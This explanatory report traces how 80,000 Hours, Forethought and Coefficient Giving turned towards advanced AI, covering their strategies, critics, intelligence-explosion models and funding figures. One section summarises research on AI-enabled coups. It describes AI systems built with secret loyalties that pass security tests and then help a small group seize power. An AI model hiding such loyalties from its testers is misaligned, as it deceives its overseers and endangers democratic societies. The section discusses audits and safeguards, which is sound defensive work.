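80,000 Hours therefore added a section on AI to its website, along with new articles on the misuse of AI to cause catastrophes and on gradual disempowerment, in which people could hand control to AI bit by bit. In June 2025 it also revised its ranking of problems. According to its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), it put AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses AI to seize control, near the top. It removed three "meta" problems: building effective altruism, improving institutional decision-making, and global priorities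 research, which compares causes. The staff said that ways of solving problems had always been hard to rank against the problems themselves, and that they still thought all three were very important. The change may well have made the list clearer, but it also left AI as the only one of the three areas recommended in 2016 still on it.

The staff no longer investigate problems unrelated to the effects of advanced AI. They have warned readers that their views on other problems, which come mostly from past research, probably won't stay current. By November 2026 the site's main menu featured AI careers and an automated AI career adviser, but the site still listed factory farming, global health and climate change among the core problems.

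The podcast's planned move towards AI added to a switch to video that had begun in late 2024. YouTube accounted for 64% of the audience's time in June 2025, up from 20% in 2024. Michelle Hutchinson moved from running the advising team to leading the podcast, partly so that Rob Wiblin, its longest-serving host, could spend more time recording. The team considered publishing three episodes a week and hired two more hosts.

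Advisers already favoured people interested in AI before the announcement, so their work changed less. They set a higher standard for applicants, which reduced calls by about 20%, and began offering calls to people they thought could contribute to AI safety soon. By the end of 2025 they were also testing AdvisorBot, which helps people prepare for calls and look for jobs.

The job board still covers other causes. Conor Barnes, who runs it, wrote in the comments on the announcement that its staff would spend less time looking for new roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change. They would rely more on outside evaluators such as GiveWell to identify good employers, and so might miss less established ones. Barnes still considered pandemic preparedness and nuclear security relevant, expecting both to matter if AGI came soon.

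80,000 Hours closed its headhunting service, which gives employers lists of suitable candidates, in January 2021 when early data suggested it was less cost-effective than advising. It reopened the service in 2023, partly because staff thought transformative AI was now more likely to come soon, which favoured programmes that get results quickly. The service now works with employers in AI safety and governance, including some in biosecurity. In April 2025 the team introduced an automated search that needed as little as five minutes of a person's time, compared with two to five hours for the old searches. Within months, staff began partly reversing this change because they decided that a few excellent searches for the most important employers were more valuable than many good ones, and that excellent searches required a human headhunter working with the AI tools.

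The only new programme was video, which has focused on AI from the start. 80,000 Hours decided in mid-2024 to create it, and its head started work in early 2025. In July the team launched a YouTube channel, AI in Context, with a 34-minute film about AI 2027, a scenario in which AI advances very fast. The film had 5.1 million views by the September review.

### The separation from Effective Ventures

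80,000 Hours completed its legal exit from Effective Ventures on 1 April 2025, twelve days after announcing its turn to advanced AI. It had decided to leave much earlier. *Announcing our plan to become an independent organisation* dates from December 2023, when Effective Ventures was making all its projects independent.

The collapse of the FTX exchange was indirectly connected to the new strategy. After the collapse, Howie Lempel, the chief executive of 80,000 Hours, left to run Effective Ventures' British charity on an interim basis and later decided not to return. An interim chief executive led 80,000 Hours through 2023, and the staff found it hard to make ambitious long-term plans until Bowerman took over in January 2024. They say the stability since then gave them time to develop the new strategy.

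The separation also led 80,000 Hours to name a new five-member board for its operating company. The directors included a deputy director of the UK's AI Security Institute, someone who worked at Open Philanthropy, and a former chief executive of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. This board is unlikely to object to a focus on AI, but the staff had adopted that strategy before the board took over.

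### Objections from the community

Many comments on the announcement were about newcomers who want to do good but haven't settled on a cause. They could find 80,000 Hours through a web search and learn about several causes. The commenter zdgroff was disappointed despite working full-time on AI. zdgroff noted that most people in the movement don't rank existential risk as their top cause, and that about 30% say they would not have joined if the movement had not focused on their top cause. An organizer of the University of Chicago's effective altruism group had been asking students at the end of an introductory course to apply for 80,000 Hours advising, but expected to stop and did not yet know where to send them instead.

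Staff acknowledged this drawback. Chana Messinger, who had just joined to run the video programme, called it "definitely a hit" but thought it worth taking. Arden Koehler, who led the website team, said the audience might shrink, though she hoped the urgency of the new message would attract others, such as older people. She argued that careers differ so much in their effects that being frank with a smaller audience could still do more good. Bowerman, who had come to effective altruism through global health, apologized for not having done more to soften the news, and said the organization existed to help solve pressing problems, not to recruit for the movement.

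The staff accepted the loss for that last reason, but judging by the survey figures, it could be large whatever the organization's purpose. However, the old arrangement was less neutral than it looked. The Chicago organizers had already felt uncomfortable presenting the advising as good for every cause when they knew it leaned towards AI. Several commenters preferred that 80,000 Hours say so openly.

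Other critics accepted the case for AI advice but wanted it to have its own brand. In a comment on 80,000 Hours' announcement, a user called Rockwell proposed a sister organization for AI and a small, broad service under the old name, arguing that newer projects could not soon replace thirteen years of refinement, search rankings and public trust. Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours replied that the staff had considered a separate AI website and might still create one, but that the existing site did not convey how urgent they thought the problem was. Koehler told another reader that the staff were not considering a whole new organization, which would take time they might not have. She personally leaned weakly towards changing the existing site rather than creating a second one, which would have to build an audience from nothing. She also argued that an organization impartial between causes should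 tell its existing readers which problem it thinks most urgent.

Both sides wanted to reach people who had not yet chosen a cause. A reader who had managed the French translation of the career guide said they would have skipped a site about AI careers. The general site had led them to effective altruism and eventually to AI, which had received the largest share of their donations the previous year. One account is weak evidence, but it suggests how a broad front page could bring more people into AI work than a narrow one. The staff replied that they would keep describing themselves as a source of advice on careers with impact, make the focus on AI much clearer, and test different wordings on users.

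Some readers also objected that 80,000 Hours had not consulted anyone outside the organization before deciding. A student who had used its advice to move from clinical medicine towards biosecurity thought that even a few months' warning would have helped other career services prepare to take on more people. An AI safety researcher found it odd that the views of one organization's staff should decide something that would affect the whole movement, but praised them for acting publicly on their beliefs.

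The closest staff reply came from Messinger, who said 80,000 Hours had been discussing the change for more than a year. Fenwick added that the staff had published the strategy partly so that other groups could adjust their plans. An independent charity doesn't need the movement's permission to change its work, but the request for notice is harder to dismiss because a year of discussion left plenty of time to warn the groups that would take on its users.

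One forum user asked 80,000 Hours to commit in advance to returning to its broader work if AGI turned out to be further off than it expected. For example, it could promise to return if annual investment in AI fell below a set amount, or if AI models had not passed a set benchmark by 2030. The user did not suggest specific numbers. The user wanted to reassure people in other causes that an emergency measure would not become permanent.

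80,000 Hours does not appear to have published any such conditions. Fenwick told other critics that the staff would watch their own performance, look for unexpected harms and check whether events matched their expectations. In its current strategy, from May 2026, 80,000 Hours (2026) calls itself "cause-neutral" and says its work would change if it no longer thought AI the most pressing problem, but it gives no test for deciding when that has happened. AI has kept advancing quickly, so conditions like the ones proposed would probably not have been met yet.

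Good conditions would be hard to write. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can change a lot in a year, as Wiblin discussed in a 2026 podcast episode. According to Longterm Wiki's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, expected dates moved sharply closer and then further away again, so a promise tied to forecasts might have forced the organization to change direction twice. The proposed conditions also test only how fast AI is developing, but AI could stop being the best use of another career because enough people already work on it. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work on reducing AI risks and says its ranking would have to change if everyone followed its advice, so it could sensibly set a threshold for the number of people too.

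A more basic difficulty is that 80,000 Hours may be slow to notice if another problem overtakes AI, because its staff have stopped investigating most of the candidates. They base their ranking mainly on the work of outside researchers and advisers, and name Coefficient Giving and Forethought as examples. Forethought now studies AI strategy, so it may be slow to notice too. Koehler has disputed that 80,000 Hours regards the comparison of causes as finished, but the organization now depends on others to continue it.

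### Who gives general career advice now

In its announcement, 80,000 Hours referred people to Probably Good, which advises on a wider range of problems, and Animal Advocacy Careers, which covers work for animals. Barnes described the three organizations' job boards as a rough division of labour, with 80,000 Hours covering existential risks, Probably Good leaning towards global health and Animal Advocacy Careers covering animal welfare. By early 2026, the problem ranking page also referred readers to Probably Good if they could not get motivated by the problems listed or wanted more general advice.

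Of the two, only Probably Good comes close to replacing the old 80,000 Hours, though it is uncertain how much of the demand it can meet. One critic called the alternatives "minnows" and Rockwell called them newer and smaller, but neither gave figures for staff or users. A full replacement would need to handle more than a thousand advising calls and several million website visits a year. One commenter who welcomed the shift had looked at Probably Good's site again and found it much better than before, which is an encouraging sign of quality but not evidence that it could serve that many people.

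Student volunteers also do some of this work. Another university group had required individual career conversations in its introductory course, using a planning sheet borrowed from 80,000 Hours. Its mentors were most useful to students who were curious about effective altruism or had questions about graduate school, and they did not claim a professional adviser's specialist knowledge. The Centre for Effective Altruism said that it would continue to promote the movement's principles without favouring one cause, and that it might help fill gaps that 80,000 Hours was leaving. The suggestion to start a career service for biosecurity or nuclear security does not seem to have led to one so far.

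### Results up to late 2026

80,000 Hours has continued to grow. Its *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025 reports 50 main staff. Operations was the largest team, with 15 people. Another twelve worked in career services (advising, headhunting and the job board), seven on the podcast, six on the website and four on video. In May 2026 Koehler wrote that a staff shortage was still one of the main limits on the organization's work and advertised eight more positions.

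Headhunting has the clearest results. In *80 000 hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*, De Santis reported in summer 2026 that the service had helped place more than 40 people since 2025. In the latest quarter it ran 187 searches for 79 organizations, more than in all of 2024. Employers contacted about three times as many of the recommended candidates as in a normal quarter. But around half of the people employers eventually hired for these roles had never been in the team's database of 16,000 candidates. Some of the people it helped place would presumably have found similar jobs anyway, but De Santis did not estimate how many.

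Results from the job board were more mixed. The staff surveyed 91 employers and learned of about 181 new placements. At the 45 that gave usable answers, about a fifth of the best candidates had come through the board, and employers' median rating of it stayed at 8 out of 10. But employers were receiving more weak applicants from it than in 2024. The survey covered roles in all causes, so it can't show how many people went into AI.

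The video team's films have drawn large audiences. A second film, about an incident in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", passed three million views. By mid-2025, people had already spent more than twice as many hours with the organization's material as in all of 2024, largely because of video. In the two years before that, costs had risen by 56% and hours by only 30%, which raised the cost per hour.

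Past experience is a reason to interpret those hours cautiously. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on online advertising and sponsored videos over two and a half years, and found in 2025 that the advertisements were not attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted. It planned to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million. Website visits then fell in 2025, which the staff attributed mainly to those cuts. The staff have also said that YouTube viewers may be less engaged than the rest of the audience.

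The new edition of the career guide, due out from Penguin Random House in late May 2026, was a partial exception to the new focus. The staff went ahead with it because they had a contract and most of the text. It has two new chapters on AI but still teaches readers how to compare problems for themselves.

There was less public evidence about 2026 as a whole. 80,000 Hours promises to update its *Organisational reviews* every six months, but in September the newest one still covered the end of 2025. Nothing published by then compared how many people were moving into AI work with how many might have done so under the old strategy, or estimated how many people interested in other causes had gone without advice.

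## Forethought, from global priorities research to AI strategy

80,000 Hours bases its ranking of problems partly on the work of Forethought, a small British research organization that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. Forethought's predecessor, the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, closed in 2024. The philosopher William MacAskill co-founded both.

### The old foundation

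MacAskill and Laura Pomarius announced the Forethought Foundation in December 2018 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. They wanted to complement the Global Priorities Institute, which has also since closed, by supporting academics outside Oxford who studied how to use resources to improve the world as much as possible. They were most interested in longtermism, the claim that altruists should above all try to improve the very long-run future, and they offered to fund research that criticized or defended it.

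The Foundation began with four staff, including one researcher in philosophy and one in economics. It planned to spend between £1.12 million and £1.47 million over 2019 and 2020, more than half of it on fellowships, scholarships and small grants for students. Open Philanthropy gave it £278,488. Global Priorities Fellows had to be taking a master's degree or doctorate, usually in philosophy or economics. They received £5,000 a year, attended a yearly event in Oxford and could apply for full funding.

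The fellowship advertisement on PhilJobs, a jobs site for philosophers, listed questions that applicants might study, including whether maximizing expected value is still the right rule when a choice offers a tiny probability of an enormous benefit. Philosophers can study this question without discussing charity, but the answer affects which cause a donor should choose. A donor who rejects the rule has much less reason to pay for a one-in-a-billion cut in the risk of extinction, however many future lives are at stake.

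By March 2022 the Foundation's three main research areas were longtermism, reducing global catastrophic risk, and affecting the very long run. It was not neutral between causes, since global poverty and animal welfare were not among them, though its fellows were free to argue against its starting point. In January 2023 it was still advertising a summer programme on economic theory and global prioritization, but it shut down in 2024. There is little public explanation for the closure, and the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry, *Forethought Foundation*, cites only MacAskill's website and a LinkedIn page for the date.

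### The new organization

MacAskill, Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar founded the new Forethought, which began work in mid-2024 and announced itself in March 2025. They thought AGI might come soon, and said the most likely date for AI to be doing most AI research and development was two to eight years away (2027 to 2033). They expected this to speed up technological progress in general and thought society was unprepared.

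Forethought described itself as a new team and project that had used the old Foundation to start its operations. When a forum reader asked whether the Foundation still existed, a team member replied that in most relevant senses it did not. The fellowships had ended, and the continuity was mainly legal and administrative. The founders apologized for the confusing name, saying they had considered about 500 others and liked none of them better.

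That answer is fair about the programmes but leaves out some continuity of ideas, because MacAskill carried on with questions he had been asking since 2018. However, the Foundation gave money to academics around the world, while Forethought employs a few researchers and publishes their work, mostly on its own website. Its founders wanted it to stay small, give senior researchers a lot of freedom and take strange ideas seriously. Their stated models were the Future of Humanity Institute and Davidson's former team at Open Philanthropy, which had written long reports on when AI would transform the world.

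This freedom has limits. A colleague commenting on the October 2025 recruitment post *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought (maybe)* warned that people who do their best work out of pure curiosity might not fit in. Staff discuss which research to prioritize and care about whether it has an effect. A doctoral student on the old fellowship would have faced much less of this pressure.

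### What "AI macrostrategy" means

Forethought calls its field AI macrostrategy. This is the most general part of AI strategy, and it starts with working out which problems advanced AI will create. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who has recommended a grant to Forethought, described the work as asking which questions people are missing and what mistakes they are making.

An analyst at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy might study how to stop chip smuggling into China, while a macrostrategy researcher would ask whether the United States could slow its AI research without losing its lead. In October 2026 Forethought argued that it probably could, because it has about nine times China's computing power for AI, which matters more than being a few months ahead. Forethought writes for specialists in companies, think tanks and government, and mostly leaves direct work with policymakers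 to others.

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse set out the overall agenda in March 2025. They argued that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. Governments and companies would then face a series of hard-to-reverse decisions about issues such as new weapons of mass destruction and the legal status of digital minds. Work on AI safety usually focuses on misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought that people would still have to make most of these decisions even if AI were perfectly aligned, and that they could not always leave them to future AI systems.

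### Whether automated AI research could speed itself up

This agenda is much more urgent if AI progress becomes very fast, so Davidson and Daniel Eth studied whether it would. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* summarizes their paper. They imagined AI systems that do all of AI research, from choosing questions to testing new models. Such systems could improve AI software, the improved AI could do better research, and the cycle could repeat. Eth and Davidson asked whether this could produce a runaway acceleration, which they call a software intelligence explosion, even if nobody built more chips.

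Their method combines a model, an estimate from past data and an argument about obstacles. The result depends mostly on one number, usually called *r*: the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. In a simplified version of the model, the chips stay fixed and efficiency has just doubled. Two things then change:

- The same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast.
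- The easiest ideas are gone, so the next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one.

Putting these together gives the pace:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

If *r* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and progress continues at a steady rate. Each doubling is faster than the last if *r* is above 1, which is the runaway case, and slower if *r* is below 1, so the acceleration fades.

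Eth and Davidson looked at how much past research effort had improved AI algorithms, and concluded that the feedback could plausibly outweigh diminishing returns. They then considered two obstacles that the simple model ignores. Training a new AI system from scratch takes months, and testing new algorithms often needs a lot of computing power, which automated researchers cannot increase if the supply of chips is fixed. They saw possible ways around both obstacles, but concluded only that automation could set off a software intelligence explosion, not that it would.

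The estimates of *r* are the weak point. A commenter called Serhat, who had read several of Forethought's papers, pointed out that the estimate for computer vision runs from 0.8 to 2.4. If the first doubling takes six months, the next two take four months and then less than three at an *r* of 2.4, but seven months and then eight and a half at 0.8. The data are therefore consistent with both an explosion and a slowdown. Serhat also objected that the paper uses the number of researchers as a stand-in for research effort and extends past trends into a very different future.

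Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raised the further problem that much of what looks like better algorithms may be better data, or may come from a few innovations that yield large gains only when developers train with far more computing power. If so, automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips might struggle to repeat past gains. But Epoch AI also thought some earlier analyses had used overly conservative estimates, so correcting the figures would not necessarily make an intelligence explosion less likely.

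Forethought has kept working on the question in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which tried to estimate the size of the effect. One reader there worried that the formal presentation would make crude guesses look like evidence, and Forethought published a reassessment of the model in October 2026. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* responds to the objection that AI would need years to collect examples of every job before it could do them all. It argues that the explosion would happen inside a data centre first. There, AI that was extremely good at AI research would design a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does, and companies could collect those within months. This argument is coherent, but it assumes that AI research doesn't run into the same shortage of data.

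A forum post, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, called for new tests. A commenter liked the idea but suspected that existing machine learning research already provided most of the data anyone would want, and suggested instead studying what stops AI from automating real tasks. For now, the work gives good reason to take an explosion seriously, which may be enough for an organization that wants people to prepare, but it doesn't support a precise probability.

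### How a small group might seize power

Davidson wrote the second paper, published in April 2025, with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They asked whether one person or a very small group could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. This time they reasoned without an equation, considering what usually protects a country from a coup and whether AI would remove that protection.

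Today a leader who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers, officials and engineers to go along with it, and many of them may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described three ways AI could make their cooperation unnecessary:

- A head of state or a general could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- The people running an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties. A military robot, for instance, might pass every security test and then help with a coup once the army has deployed it.
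- Senior people in an AI company or government could keep the best AI for themselves, and use its skill at planning, persuasion, cyberattack or weapons design to gain power until they could stage a coup.

"AI-Enabled Coups" concludes that AI creates a new and serious risk of coups. It recommends that AI companies write and enforce rules against misuse, check their models for secret loyalties, and give several parties access to their most capable systems. It also recommends that governments limit how officials use AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers.

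Serhat asked where the evidence was that these threats are likely, and how anyone would test whether the safeguards work. Evidence of likelihood is hard to provide because nobody has yet staged a coup this way. The paper shows that the routes are possible but doesn't establish how probable they are. Testing safeguards is easier, at least for hidden loyalties, because researchers could deliberately plant one in a model and see whether auditors find it. Forethought planned to support technical research in 2026 on detecting hidden loyalties.

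### What survived of the old agenda

In August 2025 MacAskill published *Better Futures*, a series of essays, two of them written with Moorhouse. Longtermists have mostly tried to prevent human extinction and other permanent disasters. MacAskill argued that they should put more effort into improving the futures in which humanity survives, because those futures could still fall far short of the best one possible.

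The Foundation had been interested in this long before the pivot. In its 2018 advertisement, it asked whether any good enough civilization would eventually agree on the correct moral view. If not, it suggested, improving society might do more for the long run than preventing extinction. One of the *Better Futures* essays is called "Convergence and Compromise".

This kind of work continued in 2026. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists a February paper, written with Davidson and Mia Taylor, on moral public goods, which are things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. People may underfund these goods even when everybody cares about them. Suppose each person values a dollar spent on ending factory farming at one cent of their own money. Nobody will give alone, because they would give up a dollar for something worth a cent to them. But if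 a thousand people agree to give a dollar each, each of them gets what they consider ten dollars' worth of good. So whether future people can make such agreements might matter a great deal, even if their values stay the same.

In April MacAskill published *The Saturation View*, a paper on population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes with different numbers of people. Forethought posted another piece that month on the value of moral diversity. Philosophers at the old Foundation could have worked on either topic, and AI is not essential to the arguments.

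Forethought has kept more of the Foundation's philosophy than of its fellowships. But it studies philosophical questions mainly to decide what to aim for after AGI, and a small team chooses the questions. Students can no longer apply to the Foundation for funding, including for work that argues against longtermism.

### How much of the work compares causes

Very little of Forethought's output in 2026 compares AI with other causes. Forethought's *Sitemap* (2026) shows 26 newsletter articles from January to early April. The later newsletter articles, forum posts and podcast episodes that are easy to find bring the total to about 55, excluding repeats and reposts of older essays. None of the titles suggests a comparison between AI and global health, farm animals or any other cause unrelated to AI. About half a dozen of the pieces are mainly philosophical, and most of the rest are about AI systems,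 their effects on politics, or competition in space. Some pieces may include comparisons that their titles don't mention, but probably not many.

A few come close. In January MacAskill and Taylor questioned the view that altruists have more influence if AGI arrives soon, a view that affects how altruists should divide their effort between early and late arrival dates. Forethought's *Follow our research* lists a July podcast on whether large donors should save their money for the intelligence explosion. An October episode covered how philanthropy might help bring about better futures. These mainly help people who have already decided to spend money on AI and the long-run future.

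*Better Futures* is harder to classify. It compares preventing extinction with improving the futures in which people survive, and these two goals are broad enough to count as rival cause areas. If they are counted that way, Forethought still does some cause prioritization, all of it within longtermism.

Its staff also apply the old three-part test of neglectedness, importance and tractability to AI problems. When a forum reader asked in 2025 whether the organization would work on gradual disempowerment, a researcher said it was in scope but gave three reasons for personal doubt, which roughly match the test. The researcher thought that people would probably see the worst versions coming and stop them, that the other versions might be strange without being terrible, and that it would be hard to steer history away from the bad ones. The reader answered that people can see a disaster coming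 and still fail to stop it, because each company or country gains by carrying on. Colleagues at Forethought were more worried than the researcher.

### Staff, money and influence

In its *2025 Fundraiser*, Forethought planned a 2026 baseline budget of $4.1 million with 12.93 full-time equivalent staff, or $5.1 million with 16.02 if it raised enough to expand. The baseline is about five times what Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigations team spent in 2025. In November 2025, Forethought had enough money to last until mid-December 2026 and was asking for $3.9 million more to pay for the expansion until June 2027.

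Forethought started with funding from two wealthy donors, whom it did not name, and by late 2025 it reported having raised $5.2 million in 12 months from individuals and institutions. Coefficient Giving recommended it to other donors, but Good Ventures, the movement's largest source of money, did not fund it directly. Forethought said that Good Ventures had decided the organization was not a good fit for the foundation's preferences.

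Almost everything known about Forethought's influence comes from Forethought or from people who support it. In Forethought's *Donate*, written for potential donors, the organization makes several claims:

- It published more than 20 research papers in its first year.
- 80,000 Hours told it that its research was one of the main influences on the new problem ranking, which put extreme concentration of power second.
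- Its research led Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, to create a venture fund for AI safety.
- It advises staff at leading AI companies, and its researchers contributed to the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts.

The 80,000 Hours ranking did change as Forethought describes. But MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, so its agreement is weaker evidence than an unconnected organization's would be. Forethought gives no details of what any AI company did differently after its advice.

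Some researchers outside the organization do credit it. Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher, said that Forethought had been among the biggest influences on his research and had raised areas he hadn't considered. Nanda thought the coup research had been somewhat influential and reported that important people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind rated the team highly, but admitted having read little of the work. Serhat argued that citations, podcast views and praise from colleagues do not show that any risk has fallen, and asked what finding would persuade Forethought that a major part of its agenda was wrong. The head of Forethought had already called the organization a "high variance bet" whose value is hard to quantify.

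## Coefficient Giving, the largest funder and its own research teams

Forethought's founders modelled it partly on the Open Philanthropy team where Tom Davidson used to write long reports on AI. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is better known for its grants, but it has employed researchers to work out what to fund since it was a project inside GiveWell. Its spending on AI grew several times over after 2022, and by 2026 nearly all its other programmes had larger budgets too. But some of its best-known AI researchers left during this period, and the team that still has "cause prioritization" in its name works on global health.

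### Worldview diversification

Under its policy of worldview diversification, Coefficient Giving puts substantial sums behind each worldview that its leaders find highly plausible. It has never put all its money behind the one cause its staff think is best. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky explained the need for this policy by comparing malaria nets with campaigns to free hens from cages.

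GiveWell estimated at the time that its top charity could prevent the loss of a year of life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that the campaigns spared more than 200 hens for each dollar. If each hen gets two years that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years (200 × 2 × 0.25), or one for a cent. For donors who value a hen's year as much as a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. For donors who value the person's year 100 times as much, the campaigns still do 100 times as much good. Donors who think hens don't suffer in any way that matters should give the campaigns nothing. Very few views make the two options about equal, so better data on hens or nets probably won't settle the choice.

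A funder could respond by picking its best-guess worldview and funding only that. Karnofsky took this option seriously because a charity can't go bankrupt by backing the wrong theory, so it has less reason than an investor to diversify. He rejected it mainly because of diminishing returns, guessing that in a field like farm animal welfare, ten times the money might do only twice as much good. If there are ten worldviews, and money spent on one does five times as much good as money spent on any of the others, splitting the budget evenly produces 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while putting it all into the best one produces 5 × 2 = 10.

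On the same assumptions, though, concentrating the money on the best worldview does more good when that worldview is more than nine times as good as the rest, and the hen example involves factors of 100 or 10,000. Karnofsky acknowledged that the argument for dividing the money fails when one option is better by orders of magnitude. He doubted that any was, partly because intelligent people who know the case for each worldview still reject it. Dividing the money therefore depends on distrusting very large ratios, and someone who trusts them will think it wastes most of the money.

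Karnofsky also made arguments that don't depend on the ratios being close. People with different values might agree, before they knew which of them would be rich, that the rich one should fund everybody's causes up to the point of diminishing returns. A funder with staff in many fields can also change direction quickly if its leaders change their minds.

Coefficient Giving's current explanation, *Worldview Diversification*, relies more on the claim that there may be no common scale for measuring different kinds of good. It names four worldviews, centred on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and animal welfare. The leaders divide money among them according to how credible they find each one overall, and accept that the result won't be the best possible by any single standard.

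In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) objected that separate pots of money lead to inconsistent relative values. Suppose, as an invented example, that $1,000 buys either ten years of human life or better lives for 100,000 hens this year, and either ten years or better lives for 200,000 hens next year. Moving $1,000 from hens to people this year, and back again next year, would help 100,000 more hens without losing any years of human life. A funder with fixed pots would miss this gain. Sempere had little inside knowledge and thought the real scheme was probably more sophisticated than the one he criticized, but the objection applies wherever money doesn't move between the pots.

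This policy is the main difference between Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. If Coefficient Giving's leaders also decided that AI was the most pressing problem, they would have a reason to spend more on AI, but not enough reason to stop funding malaria work. Coefficient Giving recommends diversification for very large sums and thinks smaller donors can reasonably stick to one area, so the policy doesn't imply that 80,000 Hours was wrong.

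The policy also limits what research can do. If the worldviews share no common scale, no study can show how much funding AI should get relative to malaria, so the funder's leaders must make its largest decision by judgement.

### Where the money went

In *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Berger wrote that about 70% of giving up to the end of 2022 went to global health and wellbeing and 30% to what the staff then called longtermism. An internal review then led to a plan to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if the staff could find enough grants that met a higher standard. Over the same period, Open Philanthropy cut its support for GiveWell's recommendations to $100 million a year. Berger explained that other large donors GiveWell had attracted were already funding many of its best opportunities. Open Philanthropy's in-house health programmes, which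 fund work such as vaccine development and advocacy for better aid policy, also seemed likely to achieve more per dollar, though with a higher risk of failure.

Coefficient Giving does not seem to have published a full yearly breakdown by cause. Its old grants database mostly left out money from donors other than Good Ventures, and Open Philanthropy warned in 2025 that the database was becoming a less accurate picture of its work. The table therefore combines figures from several of Coefficient Giving's reviews and announcements. Most of the AI and biosecurity figures come from *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and the total for 2026 comes from Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

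| Year | Total | AI | Biosecurity | GiveWell's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | over $650M | no figure | no figure | $350M (54%) |
| 2023 | over $750M | no figure | no figure | at least $129M (17%) |
| 2024 | over $650M | $168M (26%) | $30M (5%) | $87M (13%) |
| 2025 | over $1B | $351M (35%) | $65M (6%) | no figure |
| 2026 | about $2B expected | over $1B expected (about half) | over $150M by September | $1B committed |

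The shares are approximate because most of the totals are minimums. The 2024 total comes from an encyclopedia article, *Coefficient Giving*, but it is consistent with Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), in which Berger wrote that giving had risen by more than 50% to over $1 billion.

Coefficient Giving's total funding hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, while its funding for GiveWell's recommendations fell by more than $260 million. Some of that difference presumably went to catastrophic risks and some to the in-house health programmes, but the published figures don't show how much went to each. AI probably displaced some spending on global health in those years.

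After that, new AI funding mostly added to other giving instead of replacing it. From 2024 to 2025 the AI figure rose by $183 million, while funding outside AI and biosecurity also rose, from roughly $450 million to $580 million. AI's share still grew, and the table may understate it. Coefficient Giving's *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team* gives an expected total of over $500 million for the catastrophic-risk division in 2025, about $85 million more than the AI and biosecurity figures combined. The difference may include policy grants, since the AI figure covers technical safety, security and field-building. By this measure, catastrophic risks rose from 30% of funding before 2023 to about half in 2025.

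The 2026 figures for AI, biosecurity and the GiveWell commitment add up to more than the $2 billion that Smith reported, even before counting farm animals, scientific research or economic growth. One likely reason is that GiveWell may not spend its whole allocation within the year. Whatever the exact total, both sides of the organization were growing fast. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving reported its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organization called Resolution. Its largest grant of any kind went to bed nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for which Coefficient Giving provided $212 million and GiveWell another $64 million.

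### The billion dollars for GiveWell

In December 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, a little over a tenth of what it expected to give that year. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) explains that staff chose the amount so that the last dollar given through GiveWell would do about as much good as the last dollar given through their own health programmes. To compare the two, they converted GiveWell's cost-effectiveness scores into their own.

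Researchers at GiveWell and Coefficient Giving scored samples of each other's grants. In 2025 they nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants but differed by a factor of about three over Coefficient Giving's, many of which pay for policy work or research that may not succeed. Coefficient Giving's staff gave both sets of researchers equal weight and corrected an assumption about how much of GiveWell's benefit comes from better health. These changes raised the staff's rating of GiveWell's recommendations by 44%. Few funders let outsiders score their grants and then change their budgets in response. The exercise also shows how uncertain the scores are, even for grants that all aim to help people alive today.

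Seven months later Coefficient Giving raised the commitment to $1 billion, nearly as much as it had committed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade. It called this a one-off surge. The main reason given in Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) is that Berger and Otis Reid, who runs the global health division, expected much more money for such programmes in future, from Good Ventures and others. If new donors will soon fund the same programmes, a funder can save lives more cheaply by spending before they arrive. Charities also need time to hire and expand before they can use larger sums well.

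As part of the same change, the division halved its standard for grants, from a year of healthy life for every $50 to a year for every $100. By the December conversion, the new standard equals 4.5 on GiveWell's scale, and GiveWell was still turning down anything below 6. Coefficient Giving could therefore do more good by sending money to GiveWell than by funding the weakest grants its new standard allowed.

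AI was a secondary reason for Coefficient Giving to buy more bed nets. Berger and Reid thought that transformative AI, if the world handles it safely, could make everyone much richer and reduce the need for global health giving later. A fixed sum set aside for global health should then be spent sooner. The same expectation about AI led 80,000 Hours to stop researching malaria.

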